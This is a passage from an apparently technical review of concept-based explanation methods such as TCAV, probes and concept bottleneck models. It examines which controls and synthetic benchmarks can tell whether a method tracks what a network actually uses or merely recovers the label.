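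On a standard set of photographs with 100 classes, the label-free model's accuracy was 65.3% with shuffled concepts and 64.8% with the real ones. A hard bottleneck trained on shuffled concepts scored 1.0%, the same as guessing. Park had to switch off the label-free method's quality filter for this test because it would have rejected every shuffled concept. The filter can catch concepts that the model has failed to learn, but the model's accuracy did not depend on learning them.

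## Which controls separate concept use from label recovery?

Most of the usual controls can't separate concept use from label recovery. They break the concept's association with the label along with everything else about the concept, so even a method that only recovers the label correctly reports no effect. More useful controls remove the concept itself but keep the association, hold the label fixed, or edit the model's input.

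### Random concepts and the significance test

The simplest control replaces the concept examples with random inputs, for which a working method should show no effect. Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a different random batch of control images. They then use a t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from the neutral value of 0.5.

A method that recovers the label passes this control, because random photographs are no more likely to show rain than any others. The significance test also doesn't detect the misleading concepts. For umbrellas with the 60/40 split and 30 photographs in each group, about 87% of CAVs gave a score of 1, although the layer didn't encode umbrellas. Over 500 runs, each with fresh photographs for both groups, the average score is 0.87, about 25 standard errors above 0.5. The test correctly shows that the score isn't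 due to chance, but the score comes entirely from the association with rain.

The test can also give false positives. Kim and colleagues redraw the control images for every run but keep the same concept images. Suppose the "concept" is 30 random photographs, the output is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, and the CAV is the difference of means between those photographs and 30 controls. If the photographs' average logit is, by chance, one standard error above the population mean, it will exceed the average of a fresh control batch about 84% of the time, so the TCAV scores will average 0.84. In this setup, a random concept's average score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and about nine in ten random concepts would be significant in a t-test on 500 runs. Redrawing both groups for every run avoids the problem, as does comparing the concept's score with the scores of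 many separate random concepts.

Researchers also disagree about how to make TCAV scores repeatable. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that the score for the same concept and model might be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. Using 2,000 random images in total, they got a steadier average from many small runs than from a few large ones. Schnoor and colleagues, who proposed α-TCAV, object that smaller batches make each CAV noisier. They show that, under Gaussian assumptions, one CAV trained on all the images can match the average of the split runs with no more variance, provided that each input contributes a graded value to the score. Both approaches make the score more stable without changing what the CAV represents.

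### Shuffled concept labels

Shuffling keeps the same examples but randomly reassigns which ones count as having the concept. Mincu and colleagues used it to estimate how accurate a CAV's classifier would be by chance. Shuffling has the same weakness as random concepts. After a shuffle, the "umbrella" photographs are no more likely to show rain than the others, so a method that recovers the label reports no effect and passes the control.

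The control is much more informative if we shuffle the umbrella labels separately among the rainy photographs and among the dry ones. "Umbrella" is then exactly as common in the rain as before, but within each kind of weather it is unrelated to what the picture shows. A score that comes only from the label's association with rain will remain after this shuffle.

In the coloured-bars example, the network's output weights were (2, 0), so it ignored colour, but the difference-of-means vector for "green" was (1.6, 2) and gave a sensitivity of 3.2. If we shuffle the colour labels within each orientation, the vector becomes (1.6, 1.28) on average, and the sensitivity is still 3.2. All of the apparent effect of colour therefore comes from its association with orientation. If the weights were (2, 1) and the network did use colour, the real vector would give a sensitivity of 5.2 and the shuffled one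 4.48.

This comparison needs the raw vectors, because scaling both to length one would hide the match. It also needs the size of the sensitivity, because the TCAV score is 1 in all four cases and an analyst who looked only at the score would learn nothing from the shuffle.

### Control tasks for probes

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a related control for probes that read properties of words, such as their part of speech, from a language model. Their control task assigns each word a fixed random category, so "cat" might always be in category 3 and "run" always in category 1. Because the categories are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's category. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe does well on both, its success on the real task may be due more to the probe than to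 the language model.

A control task detects a probe that is too flexible, which isn't the problem with umbrellas. With the 90/10 split, a simple probe can identify umbrellas 90% of the time from the weather alone. Such a probe would do badly on random categories, so its selectivity would be high and it would pass the control, even though the layer doesn't encode umbrellas separately.

### Do random concepts count as less faithful?

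Too much flexibility can also make measures of explanation quality unreliable. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja tested three measures of faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reproduces a network's outputs. Their sanity check was that an explanation should score worse as they replace more of it with random numbers.

An explanation here consists of concept vectors for each class and a number for each vector's importance. Kumar and Ahuja used a network that classifies photographs of objects. They began with a perfect explanation, which they copied from the weights of the network's last layer. They then randomised the importances, and finally the concept vectors as well. The table gives the share of photographs for which each measure's reconstruction picked the same class as the network:

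| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SHAP-Eval | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE-Eval | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

Random concepts scored far better than the perfect explanation on C-SHAP-Eval, the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues. C-SHAP-Eval trains an additional network, which has about a million parameters here and can probably recover the classes from almost any set of directions. The result depends on how that network is trained, since a version trained to match the logits scored about 6% in all three settings. ICE-Eval does give random concepts a worse score, but it never uses the importances, so it can't detect errors in them.

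SURF, Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, multiplies each concept score by its importance and adds up the results, without any training. It also compares the full set of class probabilities, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). By that comparison, random importances raised the error from 0 to 0.862, although the 97.5% in the table makes them look almost harmless. Kumar and Ahuja then graded seven methods that discover concepts automatically. On the same photographs, the lowest error was 0.195, and one method that matched the network's top class 98.9% of the time had an error of 0.628.

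SURF passes the sanity check, but the check doesn't penalise circular concepts. The perfect explanation describes each class by the direction that the last layer uses to compute that class's logit, which amounts to explaining "zebra" by "zebra". This is faithful to the last layer but tells the user almost nothing. Grading random concepts as worse is therefore only a minimum requirement for a measure, because an explanation made entirely of class directions can still get a perfect score.

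### Randomised networks

Other controls leave the examples unchanged and damage the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, but they tested them on saliency maps, not on concepts.

One test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. The other trained a new network on shuffled labels until it was right on more than 95% of the training examples. The network could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new examples. A map that shows what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

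Simple gradient maps changed when the team randomised the network's weights. Maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network. Maps from some other methods still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, but their positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals.

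Yona and Greenfeld (2021) dispute what the tests show in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even an untrained network may respond mostly to it. Similar maps for trained and untrained networks therefore don't prove that the method ignores the network. Yona and Greenfeld created tasks in which a trained network should respond to a different part of the image. For example, they drew a shape next to some digits and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps clearly differed from those for an untrained network. They conclude that the test, done carefully, may be too easy to help choose between methods.

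Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a method can score very well on the randomisation test by outputting random noise, because its maps before and after randomisation have nothing in common. They also argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant whatever happens in the layers above. When they blurred the regions that each method rated as important, Guided Backpropagation predicted the effect on the network's output better than the gradient maps that had beaten it in the randomisation test. The results may also depend on the type of data. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) reports that conclusions from images don't transfer directly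 to text.

A method that scored "umbrella" from a spreadsheet of labels, without using the network, would fail a randomisation test because its scores would never change. The region-based score of Crabbé and van der Schaar would fail if we randomised only the output layer, because the score doesn't use that layer. TCAV would pass, because with random output weights its score for umbrellas would be 0 or 1 by chance. But TCAV gives umbrellas a score of 1 on the trained network, which ignores them. Its score responds to changes in the network because it recovers the label through the network's own output, and a randomisation test can't distinguish that from tracking concept use.

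### Holding the outcome fixed

Suppose we build the umbrella CAV by comparing rainy photographs with umbrellas to rainy photographs without them. Both groups have the same label, so the comparison can't recover it. If the layer doesn't encode umbrellas, the groups have the same average activations and the expected sensitivity is zero. The control also gives the right answer for the coloured bars. Among vertical bars, the green and red ones differ only in colour, so the vector is (0, 2) and its dot product with the weights (2, 0) is zero. Mincu and colleagues used this design for painkillers and antibiotics.

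A single CAV still gives a score of 0 or 1 in a linear last layer, so the analyst has to redraw both groups many times and average the scores.

A more serious problem is that labels are coarse. People are more likely to put up an umbrella in a downpour than in a drizzle, and the network is probably more confident about downpours. Among rainy photographs, the umbrella CAV may get a high score because it points towards heavier rain. The same can happen with the stages of kidney injury. When a measurement defines the label, matching the groups on that measurement is safer than matching them on the label alone.

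Conditional probing applies the same idea to probes. We train one probe on the label alone and another on the label and a layer's activations. With the 90/10 split, the label alone identifies umbrellas 90% of the time. If adding the activations doesn't improve on 90%, the layer has no further information about umbrellas that the probe can read. If accuracy rises to 99%, the layer encodes information about umbrellas beyond what the label provides, but this doesn't show that the network uses that information. For example, adding the activations would improve a probe for colour in the coloured-bars network, even though that network ignores colour.

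In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) extend this to many concepts at once. Their method, ICON, estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the outcome and all the other concepts. It also reports the share that none of them explains.

One test of ICON used a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. The view through a microscope lens was added to test photographs, more often for melanoma than for other lesions, and the correlation between the lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The lens had never appeared in the training data, so the network couldn't have learned to rely on it. In the network's last two layers, ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the importance at every correlation. A linear probe's figure rose with the correlation and reached 12%, and the scores from two kinds of CAV stayed high.

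ICON was also useful in a case where the correct explanation was unknown. A network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed its output mainly to the person's sex and essentially none of it to drinking itself. A probe also ranked sex highly, but it pointed to drinking and several health measures as well. When the team retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, which supports ICON's attribution.

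These results depend partly on a convention for assigning the variation that two variables share, since the data can't determine which variable it should be assigned to. ICON assigns it to whichever variable contributes more strongly, because Rane and colleagues want to avoid false alarms. They also describe ICON as observational and recommend following it up with targeted tests.

### Why a circular concept can't take these controls

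A fully circular concept doesn't vary once the label is fixed. Every rainy photograph has the concept "rain" and no dry one does, so the rainy photographs can't supply a control group. Shuffling within each kind of weather changes nothing. Conditional probing fails too, because the label already predicts the concept perfectly. If $A$ is the activations, $C$ the concept and $Y$ the label, then

$$I(A; C \mid Y) \le H(C \mid Y) = 0$$

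The left side is the information that the activations carry about the concept beyond what the label provides. The middle term is the uncertainty about the concept that remains once we know the label. A circular concept leaves no such uncertainty, so the left side is zero for every network, whether it ignores the weather or depends on it completely. In ICON, the concept and the outcome would be two identical columns of data, and attributing an effect to one rather than the other would be arbitrary.

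This also applies to concepts assigned from a lookup table, such as "yellow" for every banana. It applies less strictly to the kidney-injury concept, which started at stage 2, while the label also included stage 1. One could compare stage 2 patients with stage 1 patients, but that would test severity rather than kidney injury.

Editing the input works as a control even when the outcome label defines the concept. If we raise the creatinine values in a healthy patient's record, the patient's actual outcome stays the same, and any change in the predicted risk must come from the edit.

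### A heart study in which controls and retraining disagreed

An explanation that passes a significance test and a same-label control on one network can still differ on another network of the same design. In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to detect atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second windows of electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings. They used 84 recordings, each about a day long. On patients outside the training set, the network ranked an AF window above a non-AF window almost 98% of the time.

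They tested three concepts (irregular timing between heartbeats, abnormal beats, and how close the window was to a change of rhythm) at three depths in the network. For each of the nine combinations, they built 200 CAVs from fresh samples of up to 300 windows per group. They compared the TCAV scores with those of 200 CAVs built from randomly labelled windows. Drawing fresh samples avoids the problem with fixed concept examples, though all the samples came from the same pool of patients.

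All three concepts are more common during AF, so the team rebuilt every CAV using only windows without AF. Six of the nine results kept their direction and stayed significant. Of the others, one reversed direction, one lost significance and one gained it.

Finally, they trained four more copies of the network with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples, and repeated the controlled analysis. The table shows what happened to the six results that had survived the control:

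| Concept | Layer | First network | Retrained: same direction | Retrained: opposite | Retrained: not significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | Positive | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Irregular timing | Middle | Negative | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Abnormal beats | Early | Positive | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Abnormal beats | Middle | Negative | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Rhythm change | Early | Positive | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Rhythm change | Final | Negative | 1 | 2 | 1 |

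Four of the six results reversed significantly in at least two of the retrained networks. Only the results for irregular timing and abnormal beats in the early layer held up in all of them.

The study is small, using one dataset and five trained copies of one network design. It appeared in the *International Journal of Advanced Computer Science and Applications*, a general computing journal rather than one specializing in interpretability or cardiology. The paper also has some errors. For example, Jennah and colleagues count a third result as replicated even though their own rule requires significance in the first network, and this result wasn't significant there. With 200 CAVs per test, even a small difference can be significant, so some of the reversals may be minor. I think the study is good evidence that reversals can happen but almost no evidence of how often they do, which is roughly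 how the team presents it.

A reversal also doesn't prove that TCAV was wrong, because each explanation could be correct for its own network. Two networks can reach similar accuracy in different ways, and their middle layers may respond differently to abnormal beats. To check whether the explanations are correct, someone would have to edit the heartbeats and see how each network responds.

Agreement across retrained networks doesn't separate concept use from label recovery. The association between umbrellas and rain is the same in every copy of the training data, so a method that recovers the label would also replicate very well. Retraining is a useful check for general claims about a kind of network.

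### The kidney-injury test, redesigned

To test whether TCAV tracks what the network uses, a repeat of the hospital study would need a concept that is associated with acute kidney injury (AKI), isn't part of its definition, and is easy to edit in the records. Raised urea nitrogen fits well, and it appeared in both of the original study's rankings of single inputs.

| Test | Comparison | A method that tracks use reports | A method that recovers the label reports |
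|---|---|---|---|
| Circular concept | Patients with AKI and patients without | An effect | An effect |
| Random concept | Two random groups of patients | No effect | No effect |
| Correlated but unused concept | Records with a dummy code that goes with AKI, and records without it | No effect | An effect |
| Concept matched on outcome | High and normal urea, with the same outcome and similar creatinine | An effect only if the network uses urea | No effect |

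We test the circular concept, AKI, first. If TCAV finds no effect of AKI in an accurate network, we look for a fault before continuing. We can also use this concept to choose the layer and the time window, as Mincu and colleagues did, and then keep those settings fixed for the other tests.

For the random concept, we redraw both groups many times. At a 5% significance level, about 5% of these random concepts should be significant. If 30% are, the threshold is too lenient, and a significant result for urea would mean little.

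For the correlated but unused concept, we add a meaningless code, A or B, to every record at random before training. The code doesn't help predict AKI, so the network should not use it. After training, we check this by switching the code in test records and seeing whether the predicted risk stays nearly the same. Then, in the records we use for the CAV, we assign code A to 90% of the patients with AKI and 10% of the others. If TCAV shows a clear effect of code A, it is recovering the label. We should then disregard its positive result for AKI, and any positive result for urea from groups with different outcomes.

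For the matched concept, we compare high and normal urea among patients who developed AKI, and again among those who didn't. Matching on creatinine as well removes much of the difference in severity, but it will also shrink the groups, because urea and creatinine usually rise together. Some patients will remain, since dehydration can raise urea more than creatinine. A positive result could then mean either that the network uses urea or that the CAV captures some other sign of dehydration.

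An intervention can separate concept use from label recovery. In each test record, we set the urea values to a typical high level and then to a typical normal level, and change nothing else. The average difference in predicted risk is the causal concept effect. The edited records should contain only combinations of values that occur in real patients, because the network may behave erratically on records unlike its training data.

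If TCAV and the intervention both show an effect, we have good evidence that the network uses urea and that TCAV detected this. If only TCAV shows an effect, the CAV has probably captured something that accompanies high urea. If only the intervention shows an effect, TCAV has missed a concept that the network uses, perhaps because the CAV represents it badly or the effect on the output isn't linear.

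Testing TCAV on concepts we can edit directly, such as urea, shows how far to trust it on concepts we can't. We don't need TCAV to tell us about urea itself, but nobody can edit "serious infection" in a hospital record by changing one number, and for concepts like that a CAV may be one of the few practical options.

The intervention would also help explain reversals like those in the heart study. We could retrain the kidney network several times and run both TCAV and the intervention on each copy. If the effect of urea changes direction in both tests, the networks differ in how they use urea. If it changes only in TCAV, the reversal comes from TCAV itself.

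## How far do synthetic benchmarks with a known answer help?

Urea is a convenient test concept because anyone can change one number in a record. Researchers who make their own data can change anything in it, for example by repainting a bar, removing a bird's beak or taking a dog out of a scene. These changes give them a known answer against which to score an explanation method. But if a method that recovers the label would score at least as well, a high score doesn't show that the method being tested finds what the model uses.

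### Three ways to draw up an answer key

One way to build a benchmark with a known answer is to control the data. Researchers choose which concepts determine the label, generate examples by that rule and train an ordinary network on them. If darkness alone determines the label "rain" in the generated pictures, the answer key lists darkness as relevant and umbrellas as irrelevant.

Another way to get a known answer is to control the model, either by setting its weights by hand or by writing it as a list of rules. The correct explanation is then certain, but the model may be unlike any trained network. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) add that a model made of rules suits only methods that use nothing but inputs and outputs. TCAV couldn't run on such a model because it needs activations and gradients.

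Researchers can also train a network as usual and then measure what it relies on. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the importance of a part $S_j$ of an input $x$ as the change in the network's output $f$ when they remove that part:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

If a network gives the correct species a probability of 0.9 for a whole bird and 0.3 for the same bird without a beak, the beak's importance is 0.6.

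The same paper separates the truth about how the data arose from the truth about the model. If a network has learned to recognise rain by a watermark on the photographs, an explanation that identifies the watermark is right about the network, regardless of what causes rain. Controlling the data establishes only the first kind of truth. Measuring the model's reliance on a feature establishes the second, but often misses features that can substitute for each other. If a network can recognise a species by either its beak or its wings, removing only one changes nothing, so both appear unimportant.

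We can check whether label recovery could match an answer key by comparing the key with two scores that are easy to compute. One uses only a table of concepts and labels. The other is Goyal and colleagues' non-causal baseline, a difference in the network's average outputs.

### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues used photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption written at the bottom. In the noise-free version, every cab has the caption "cab". At 30% noise, each photograph has a 30% chance of getting a random word, such as "rabbit", instead. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level.

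A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, and the data alone don't show which it used. The team therefore tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network had used the picture.

For cabs, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept were both high at every noise level. For cucumbers, both rose with the noise level. Saliency maps did much worse at conveying the same information. The team showed 50 people maps from the noise-free and the fully noisy network, and their ratings correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

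The image concepts were circular, because the team built each one from its class's own images. A score based only on labels would be high for the image concept in all four networks. The cab result fits that pattern, but the cucumber score changed even though the link between picture and label stayed the same. The cucumber trend is therefore evidence that TCAV responds to the network as well as to the data.

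The average-output baseline would probably show that trend too. It is low if the network relies on the caption, because a cucumber without one hardly raises the cucumber output, and high if the network has learned to use the picture. On uncaptioned photographs, the baseline and the answer key measure nearly the same thing, which is whether the network recognises a cucumber. The experiment therefore can't show that TCAV does more than compare average outputs.

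The key also has the limitation described above, because accuracy without the caption can stay high even when the caption had the larger effect. Suppose the picture adds 3 to the cab logit and the caption adds 5. Without the caption, the picture may still be enough for the right answer. High accuracy therefore doesn't establish Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the networks used the image more than the caption for cabs. To compare the two, we would also need the network's accuracy on captions with scrambled pictures. The team already had such images from building the caption concepts.

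### Dogs in bamboo forests

Yang and Kim pasted cut-out objects into photographs of scenes. Their dataset, BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods), has ten kinds of object, ten kinds of scene and 1,000 images for every pairing, or 100,000 in total. Each image has an object label and a scene label. They trained one network on each kind of label, then removed the objects or replaced the scenes with grey:

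| | Original images | Objects removed | Scenes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object network | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Scene network | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10%, so each network depended on what its labels described and could do without the rest. Objects therefore matter much more to the object network than to the scene network, and a good explanation method should reflect this. The model contrast score measures the difference:

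$$\text{MCS} = G_c(f_1, X) - G_c(f_2, X)$$

Here $G_c$ is the importance that a method assigns concept $c$, $X$ is a set of images that the network classifies correctly, $f_1$ is the network that relies on the concept more, and $f_2$ is the other network. For TCAV, $G_c$ is the TCAV score. TCAV had the highest contrast of all the methods, just ahead of the saliency method Grad-CAM.

Label recovery would also do very well on this test. "Dog" is one of the object network's labels, so the concept is circular there. In the scene network's data, dogs are equally common in all ten scenes, so they have no association with the label. A score based only on labels would therefore give "dog" the highest possible value for the object network and zero for the scene network. TCAV's top rank is good evidence that the pipeline works but very little evidence that TCAV tracks concept use.

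The ranking also depends on the scale of each method's scores. Subtracting one score from another removes any constant that a method adds to both, but it doesn't put different methods on the same scale. A TCAV score is a share of images, while the saliency scores are average brightnesses within the object's outline. A saliency method that highlights only a few pixels of each dog would have a low contrast even if it were right about both networks.

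The dog CAV may partly represent "a pasted object", because Yang and Kim built it from 100 images with a pasted dog and 100 scenes with nothing pasted in. Scenes with pasted birds or backpacks would have been better controls.

A second experiment is more promising because the networks' reliance on dogs varied. The researchers trained ten scene networks. In the first network's training data, every bamboo forest contained a dog and no other scene did. In the second, dogs appeared in two kinds of scene, and so on up to all ten. The researchers then measured accuracy on bamboo forests with and without the dog. The last column below, which we can calculate from the design, is the share of bamboo forests with a dog minus the share of other scenes with one:

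| Scenes with dogs | Accuracy with dog | Accuracy without dog | Drop (points) | Association of dogs with bamboo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 78% | 19 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 98% | 77% | 21 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 96% | 81% | 15 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 95% | 75% | 20 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 96% | 78% | 18 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 95% | 81% | 14 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 92% | 93% | −1 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 93% | 93% | 0 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 92% | 93% | −1 | 0.11 |
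| 10 | 95% | 93% | 2 | 0.00 |

TCAV's scores had the highest correlation with the drop in accuracy, again closely followed by Grad-CAM's. But the association in the last column, which doesn't involve a network, has a correlation of about 0.87 with the drop. If we instead measure association by the share of dog pictures that are bamboo forests, the correlation is only about 0.59.

This experiment could separate the two kinds of method, because the drop disappears suddenly between six and seven scenes while the association declines steadily. A method that tracks use should show the same sudden change. A high correlation isn't enough to show that a method does this, and it would have been useful to include a score based only on labels for comparison.

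### Two signals in one time series

Mincu and colleagues tested their version of TCAV on artificial time series before applying it to hospital records. Each series has ten features that fluctuate randomly over 100 time steps. Each of two concepts is tied to its own five features and is present in about half the series. When a concept is present, its five features gain a regular wave and its label switches from 0 to 1, both starting at a random time step. The team trained one network to predict both labels, and it reached 95% accuracy.

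Concept 1 is present exactly when label 1 is 1, so testing concept 1 on label 1 is circular, like testing kidney injury on the hospital network. The sensitivity was close to zero before the wave appeared and positive once it did, but a method that recovers the label would also produce this result.

Testing concept 1 on label 2 adds a negative control, because the concept should have no effect on that label. TCAV passed, with sensitivity close to zero throughout. This control is harder to pass than one with a random concept because the network needs concept 1 to predict its other label. Linear classifiers could detect the concept at every layer with about 90% accuracy, so a method that reports every detectable concept would have failed.

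Label recovery would also pass, because the team drew the two concepts independently and concept 1 therefore has no association with label 2. To catch this, we could make the concepts occur together in 90% of the series and still let concept 2 alone determine label 2. Concept 1 would then be associated with label 2 without being part of its rule.

The network might use concept 1 as a clue anyway, especially in the first few steps, when noise can hide the start of a wave. In artificial data, we can easily check this by subtracting the wave from concept 1's five features and seeing whether the prediction for label 2 changes. If it doesn't, a high TCAV score for concept 1 on label 2 must be wrong.

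### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues built a benchmark with concepts that are associated with each other. They considered BAM unsuitable, partly because real photographs make it hard to know how a concept relates to the network's predictions. Every image in their dataset, Elements, is a drawing of several objects whose colour, shape, texture, size, brightness and position the researchers control. An image belongs to the class "striped triangles", for example, if it contains a striped triangle of any colour.

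One study trained networks on three versions of a dataset. In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture are equally likely. In the second, only triangles can be red. In the third, all red objects are triangles and all triangles are red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first version and a small positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

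In the first version, only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores for "striped triangles" across several layers, as they should. In the second version, red also had a high score. A score based only on labels would also be wrongly high for red, because a picture with a red object always contains a triangle, which makes a striped triangle more likely. Elements includes a concept that correlates with the label but plays no part in the rule, which the captions, the pasted objects and the time series lack. TCAV failed on this concept, as it did on the coloured bars of Goyal and colleagues.

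Nicolson and colleagues argue that the network probably ignored red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. A network that required red would have missed the striped triangles in other colours, but one that treated red as extra evidence for a triangle could still have classified them all correctly. Red would never mislead such a network in this version of the data, because every red object is a triangle. If the network did use red in this way, the high TCAV score would be at least partly correct.

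We could settle the question by turning a red striped triangle green, or a green striped square red, and checking whether the output changes. The researchers' own software could easily draw these pictures, although a red square would be a new kind of input for a network trained without any.

One class was "solid red squares", so a cross should not have a positive influence on it. TCAV gave the cross a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. We can tell that the positive result is wrong only because the correct answer is known.

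TCAV did better on the label "striped triangles on the left". Stripes on the left had high scores, while stripes on the right often had no significant effect. This is the correct pattern, but stripes on the right aren't associated with this label either, so the result can't distinguish concept use from label recovery.

### Robots and Sudoku boards

The benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters* are for concept bottleneck models. One consists of drawings of two fictional types of robot, Glorps and Drents. Nine body parts, such as the feet and the knees, can each take two forms, and a known formula gives the probability of each type from the forms of some of these parts. The researchers can hide a concept from the model, mislabel it or replace the model's concept scores with the correct values.

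They trained a standard bottleneck model on five sets of concepts. The table shows its accuracy before and after they corrected all the concepts it was unsure about. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88%.

| Concept set | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the formula | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts people would list from a sample of robots | 77.6% | 85.7% |
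| The same concepts, labelled by an image-text model | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Concepts chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by an image-text model | 74.2% | 68.4% |

In the last three rows, giving the model the right concepts made it worse. To find out why, the team rounded each of the model's own scores to yes or no, so a score of 0.8, for example, became 1. This changed none of the answers, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had been relying on leaked information in the exact scores.

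The second row falls short of the ordinary network for another reason. The sample included only six of the ten kinds of robot foot, and the concept list named those six individually. For robots with one of the other four kinds, all the foot concepts were false, so correcting the concepts could not show whether the foot was pointed or flat. With every concept corrected, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

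A more flexible model, which represents each concept as a list of numbers, did encode the missing information. A probe trained on robots with the unfamiliar feet could read the foot's shape from those numbers with 99% accuracy. But a probe trained on the familiar feet was right only 30 to 90% of the time on the unfamiliar ones, so the information was in a form that a model trained on the familiar feet could not reliably use.

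The formula alone would not be a good answer key for testing whether the model uses a concept. The team generated the labels from the concepts, so a score based only on labels would pick out many of the right concepts. The informative results come from replacing the scores and observing what the model does.

The other benchmark, which uses Sudoku boards, is harder for label recovery. A board is valid if all 27 rows, columns and blocks contain each digit exactly once, and these 27 conditions are the concepts. The researchers made invalid boards by corrupting valid ones, for example by swapping two digits in a column. Such a swap breaks only a few conditions, so any given condition still holds on most invalid boards. All 27 would therefore count as weak clues under a score that compares how often a condition holds on valid and invalid boards, even though breaking any one of them makes a board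 invalid.

On this task, the bottleneck model could check 80% of boards at a target accuracy of 99%, while an ordinary network could check 3%. The researchers think the bottleneck model benefits from learning the conditions separately from the rule that combines them. They warn that such results should be used to diagnose models, not to rank them.

### Birds with missing parts

Another way to get a known answer is to measure how much a trained network relies on each part of a picture. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth did this in 2023 with FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds. Each of its 50 species is a particular combination of parts, such as a beak, wings and feet. The researchers remove a part and see how the network's output changes. The training pictures include birds with parts missing, so the altered birds aren't unfamiliar to the network.

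Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then converted each silhouette into a time series by following its outline and recording the distance from the centre. They also made a dataset of tables with three numbers per row. They then graded nine methods that score parts of the input, none of which was concept-based.

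One of their measures of agreement with the key has an ideal value of 1. The best average was 0.38 for the silhouettes, 0.52 for the time series and 0.98 for the tables. They conclude that no method was reliable across all three. The time-series model wasn't very accurate, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.63. The key is still valid because it describes what the model does, including its mistakes.

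The 0.98 is less impressive than it looks because the winning method, the plain gradient, is almost the same calculation as the one used to build the answer key. For the tables, the team lowered one number by 0.01 and recorded the change in the output. The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes for a tiny step, so it was bound to do well. Several of the other methods compare the input with a row of zeros. This measures something different, but where their answers differ from the key, they are scored as errors.

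Recovering the label would not necessarily match an answer key of this kind. A species might have a distinctive beak and distinctive wings that both go with its label, while the network uses only the beak. A score based only on labels would credit both, but removing the wings would show that the network doesn't use them. The same pictures could test TCAV if someone built concepts such as "curved beak" and compared their scores with the effect of swapping beaks.

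### When the network doesn't follow the rule

A common objection to these benchmarks is that a network may not learn the rule that generated its data. Several of the experiments above support this objection. In the noise-free caption data, the caption identifies cabs and cucumbers equally well, but the network depended on it more for cucumbers. In the BAM data with dogs in seven scenes, every bamboo forest contains a dog, but removing the dog did not hurt the network's performance.

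In the robot example, knees count against one of the two types in the formula. The model's knee detector did no better than guessing, so the knee scores were mostly noise. When the researchers forced the weight on knees to zero, the model became more accurate before any corrections. An explanation that gives knees no weight would be correct for that model, even though knees do matter to a robot's type.

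Nicolson and colleagues reply that they designed Elements so that a network must use the concepts correctly to be accurate, which lets them treat the rule as the truth about any accurate network. This is convincing for concepts the network can't do without. In the first version of their data, a network that ignored stripes would confuse striped triangles with plain ones. But high accuracy can't show that a network uses nothing else, as the red triangles illustrate, so the argument is weakest for correlated concepts outside the rule. Those are the ones we need in order to detect label recovery.

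A better approach is to measure what the network relies on after training, as Yang and Kim did by removing objects and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did by removing parts. The data then only have to allow these features to be removed cleanly. If the network has learned an unexpected rule, the correct answer used to score explanations changes to match it.

### From simple data to real data

Even when a benchmark's correct answers are known exactly, a method that succeeds on drawings might fail on hospital records. Yang and Kim accept that good results on their images don't guarantee correct explanations of natural ones. But they defend easy tests as a first filter, and argue that giving less weight to less important features is desirable on any dataset.

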